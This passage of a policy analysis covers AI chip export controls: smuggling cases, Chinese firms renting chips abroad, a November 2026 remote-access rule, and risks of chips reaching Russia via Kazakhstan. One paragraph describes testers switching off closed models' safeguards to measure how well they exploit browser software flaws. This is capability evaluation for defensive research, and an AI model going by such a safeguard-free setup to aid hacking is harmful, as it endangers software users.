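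| Keelung, Taiwan | 130 B300 servers | Not given | 74 servers entered China |

The four American figures add up to $974 million, but that total mixes payments with the value of goods and includes exports that never arrived. It also leaves out any undetected smuggling. Some defendants have pleaded guilty, including a broker in the Super Micro case. A Super Micro co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged the company or Nvidia.

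On 8 December prosecutors added a Chinese electronics executive to the Super Micro case (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). They allege that the executive was working on behalf of a company called Megaspeed (PBS News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Megaspeed made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

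A smuggling ring can divert a tiny share of Nvidia's output and still supply a whole Chinese lab. If each chip and its share of the server cost roughly $50,000, $510 million would buy about 10,000 chips, less than 0.2% of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. A B200 can do about 4.5 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second, so 10,000 of them would match about 45,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s. That would be enough for the 90-day training run for which Sberbank would need about 43,000 Huawei chips.

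The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Outsiders clearly know very little about the true number, but even 10,000 chips could matter a lot to a single company.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

The legal route may well be larger. From April 2024 to February 2026, the California server maker Aivres shipped goods worth at least $5.6 billion to Southeast Asia, including over $3 billion of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, ended up using the servers, according to a New York Times investigation described in *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026). Aivres belongs to the Chinese company Inspur. The United States put Inspur on its trade blacklist in 2023 but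 did not list Aivres.

One legal exporter shipped about 11 times as much, by value, as prosecutors say reached China in the Super Micro case. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because smugglers try to avoid leaving the shipping records that legal trade produces.

The United States changed its chip export rules on 19 November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that rents significant computing power to companies from arms-embargoed countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Data centres must check who owns their customers. The rule exempts commercial recommender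 systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop.

Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company and the exporter reports the sale. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get licences, according to Johnson. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions.

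Politics may have affected the rule's timing. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, says the Commerce Department was rushing to appear tough after reports that it had knowingly ignored smuggling. The department's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

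If officials enforce the rule strictly, it could deprive Chinese companies of more computing power than all the prosecutions so far have. Its effect depends heavily on what counts as "significant" and on whether a data centre in Malaysia can find out who really owns its customers.

American policy on direct sales to China has been much less consistent. Within a year the Trump administration banned Nvidia's H200, allowed it again and put a 25% tariff on it, according to Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions* (2026). In January 2026 the administration published a rule allowing licensed sales. The next day, Chinese customs officers were reportedly told to block the chips.

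### What reaches Russia

The controls on Russia have worked much better for AI chips than for ordinary electronics. China still supplies most of the sanctioned technology that enters Russia, but Russia's recorded imports of AI chips are far below their pre-war level.

Nvidia products still reach Russia, at higher prices, through unofficial channels in China, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and India, according to Tom's Hardware. They make up about 84% of the AI accelerator units sold in Russia, but the best-selling one is a gaming card that is no use for frontier training.

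Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian drug company had exported more than a thousand Dell AI servers to Russia earlier that year. At eight chips per server, that would be over 8,000 chips. If they were all H100s, each about twice as fast as an Ascend 950, they could do more than a third of the 90-day training run. But trading companies received the servers, so the chips may have gone to many different customers.

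Export controls should be easier to enforce on AI chips than on ordinary electronics, because a few large orders are easier to notice and stop than thousands of small ones. A drone factory can buy its chips a few hundred at a time from many small sellers, and it hardly matters if some are late. But a lab training a large model needs thousands of matching chips in one place, with fast networking and spare parts.

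### Kazakhstan and the Gulf

Kazakhstan shows how a friendly third country could help Russia without breaking with the West. In October 2026 Freedom Holding, a Kazakh bank, announced an order for up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips for the first computing cluster of a planned $2 billion AI centre, according to AsiaOne. In November Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told Putin that Sberbank and Yandex were welcome in his country's market and that Yandex was already its biggest employer.

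At eight chips per server, the order comes to 2,400 chips. A B300 is about as fast as a B200 at eight-bit work, so at 30% utilisation the cluster could do about 2.5 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, a quarter of the large training run. A Russian company that rented the whole cluster would need about a year for the full run. That would be slow, but the cluster would be very useful for smaller models and for the experiments that Gref says Sberbank lacks the computing power to run.

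Nobody has shown that anyone has diverted chips from Kazakhstan to Russia, or that Sberbank or Yandex has rented chips in Kazakhstan. The two companies have not said publicly whether they will move services abroad under Putin's new decree. Freedom's founder, Timur Turlov, was born in Russia but gave up his Russian citizenship in 2022 and cut his business ties there. He would risk his Nvidia supply by letting a sanctioned Russian bank use the cluster.

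The November rule should also cover rentals to Russians, since V³ Aware's *Trump administration issues end-user ID rule for overseas data centers* lists Russia among the countries whose companies it restricts. The exemption for recommender systems might help Yandex, which runs online shops as well as a search engine, but would not allow the company to train a language model.

The rule also restores older licence requirements for countries in three American export control groups. Kazakhstan has traditionally been in one of these groups, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in another. The United States can therefore set conditions before the chips leave, when it has the most leverage.

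The United States has already attached conditions to chip sales in the Gulf, where several governments have close business ties with China. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of advanced chips to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. G42 had earlier given up Chinese investments to reassure Washington. Both companies want to keep buying chips for years, so they have a good reason to keep their promises. Kazakhstan has the same incentive, but it has a long border with Russia and hosts many Russian companies, and its government would find it harder to turn Sberbank away.

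### The June order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the United States briefly tried to control access to AI models as well as chips. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person, including those living in the United States, use its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut the models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

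The order lasted from 12 to 30 June. A bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce authorities (2026) says American officials had worried that military users in China and Russia might exploit the models. The officials lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on how to release new models.

The order shows how much control a company keeps over a model that runs on its own computers. But it was far too broad to be useful against Russia in particular, since it applied equally to a British hospital and a Russian spy agency.

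The US order would have denied hackers something valuable, at least at the time. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American test of Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, on 41 recent flaws in software used by web browsers. Kimi K3 never took full control of the target program, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same results. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend that smaller countries keep open-weight models as a fallback in case they lose access to American models. More orders like this would probably drive some American allies towards Chinese models.

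### Would controls on Russia survive without controls on China?

If authoritarian partners share little with each other, export controls on each can work separately. The evidence so far supports this for large-scale training. Russia has been short of AI chips for years even though China, its most important partner, makes them, and it would probably stay short for a while even if the United States sold China more chips.

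Separate controls on Russia achieve almost nothing for published models, because Russia can download whatever Chinese companies release. Controls on China affect Russia indirectly, because if a chip shortage makes Chinese models worse, the models Russians download will also be worse.

Controls on different countries also depend on each other when smugglers use the same places, because an inspector who looks only for Chinese buyers may miss a Russian one. Hong Kong, for example, has been a transit point for sanctioned goods bound for Russia, and the Emirates and Southeast Asia are large hubs for chips.

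### Could restrictions on China end up helping Russia?

Critics of the chip controls think the controls will backfire. If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they have to buy from Huawei, which uses the money to improve its chips and build more of them. Eventually, the critics expect, Huawei will have chips to spare and sell them to Russia. Tom's Hardware argues that Western policy may have helped to create the trading bloc it was meant to prevent.

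Mishel Kondi, an analyst at C4ADS, disagrees. She told the site that China set out to become self-sufficient in 2015 with its Made in China 2025 plan, years before the chip controls. She also thinks the controls have created real problems for Chinese AI, and that China would learn to replace foreign chips faster if it had more access to them. Both views are hard to test because nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls. But China's customs officers reportedly turned away H200 chips when Washington allowed their export, so Beijing seems willing to protect Huawei's home market whatever the United States does.

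The opposite worry is that American chip sales to China would free Huawei's chips for Russia. This could happen in principle, but only after a lot of sales. Suppose Chinese companies want 2.5 million Huawei chips a year, a figure invented for illustration, and Huawei can make 1.5 million. An H200 does about twice as many eight-bit operations per second as an Ascend 950, so China would have to import 500,000 H200s to make up for the missing million Huawei chips. Until then, the imports would go to customers whose orders Huawei could not fill, and would not free any Huawei chips for export. Cheaper computing would probably also lead Chinese companies to want more of it.

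Neither argument gives much reason to expect large shipments of Chinese chips to Russia in the next year or two. After that, shipments will depend mainly on how many chips China can make. Memory is the current bottleneck, and China still lacks the best chipmaking machines. Controls on memory and machinery are therefore more likely to delay a Chinese surplus than controls on finished Nvidia chips, which mostly affect how much computing China has now. A government worried only about Russia would prioritize controls on machinery.

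### Which measure closes which route

The main tools available to the United States and its allies are location checks on chips, checks on end users, secondary sanctions and conditions on third countries. Each works against only some routes.

| Measure | China sells Russia its own chips | Smuggling | Renting abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location checks | No effect | Could reveal moved chips | Cannot identify the customer |
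| End-user checks | No effect | Help, but buyers can deceive inspectors | The main defence |
| Secondary sanctions | The main deterrent | Frighten banks and larger traders | Deter hosts with Western business |
| Conditions on third countries | Little effect | Make transit harder | Strong while the host wants more chips |

A server in a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a signed message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres and can't be in China. In Kazakhstan, which borders both Russia and China, the server would have to be much closer to the chip to rule those countries out.

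The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require exporters to build some form of location verification into advanced chips. That would help officials learn quickly of cases like the one in Taiwan, where 74 servers had moved. It would do nothing about a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia, because the chips would be where they were supposed to be.

End-user checks address renting, but they are hard to carry out. In the Super Micro case, a compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer in August 2025. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the inspectors had been deceived. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that export controls assume officials can verify who uses a chip after its sale, but give them no way to do so.

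Cloud companies already have some of the information they would need. Their billing records show how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Researchers have also trained software to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use. But Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested this method against customers who are trying to hide their activity. A customer can also spread its work over several providers. Meters inside the chip would give better evidence, but they could take up to four years to develop and four more to become common.

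Of these tools, only secondary sanctions can directly discourage Huawei or a Chinese bank from supplying Russia, though small traders have little to fear from them. Conditions on third countries can cover the data centres that sanctions on Chinese companies miss, but they work only while those countries need American chips. If Huawei could offer Kazakhstan a good alternative, Washington would lose much of its influence there.

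For Russia, the most useful combination at present is probably customer checks in neighbouring countries and secondary sanctions against large Chinese suppliers. Location checks matter more for China, because smugglers have taken far more AI chips there.

### What enforcement costs

Sanctions on Chinese companies can also hurt the government that imposes them. In July 2026 the EU sanctioned 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong as part of a package against Russia. China responded by banning exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to 14 European organisations, according to Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026).

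One of the 14 was Sindlhauser Materials, a small German company that makes precision parts and coatings. It gets almost all its rare earths from China and supplies ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the world's most advanced chips. People familiar with the matter said Sindlhauser could go out of business within months, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site Guancha (2026).

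In October the EU and China discussed a swap. The EU would remove a Chinese company it had accused of helping Russia's war from its list, and China would then remove Sindlhauser from its own. On 26 November the EU took the Chinese company Yusha Group off its Russia-related export control list. Xinhua's *China welcomes EU's removal of Chinese firm from sanctions list* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry welcomed this and said it was reviewing requests from European companies to leave China's list. Neither side named Yusha as the company in the swap, but the order of events fits the plan.

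A similar retreat had come in May, when the European Commission proposed a nine-month exemption for Yangzhou Yangjie, a Chinese chipmaker that the EU had sanctioned barely a month earlier. European carmakers had warned that they could run out of chips within weeks.

Taking one company off the sanctions list helps the Russian army only a little. The bigger problem is the precedent, which some European officials raised about the swap. A Chinese company that expects Beijing to get it off the list has less reason to fear being put on it. In the earlier invented example, a sale of scarce chips to a dependent buyer lost the seller $20 million, partly because of a 5% chance of sanctions costing $1 billion. If the seller expected the sanctions to end early and cost only $500 million, it would gain $5 million instead.

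China also seems to have learned where Europe is vulnerable. Companies that apply to buy its rare earths have to say who their customers are and how they use the material, and send photographs of the finished product. According to Guancha, the German government has no comparable information about its own companies. Europe could make its sanctions more credible by finding other suppliers for companies like Sindlhauser before it sanctions the next Chinese exporter.
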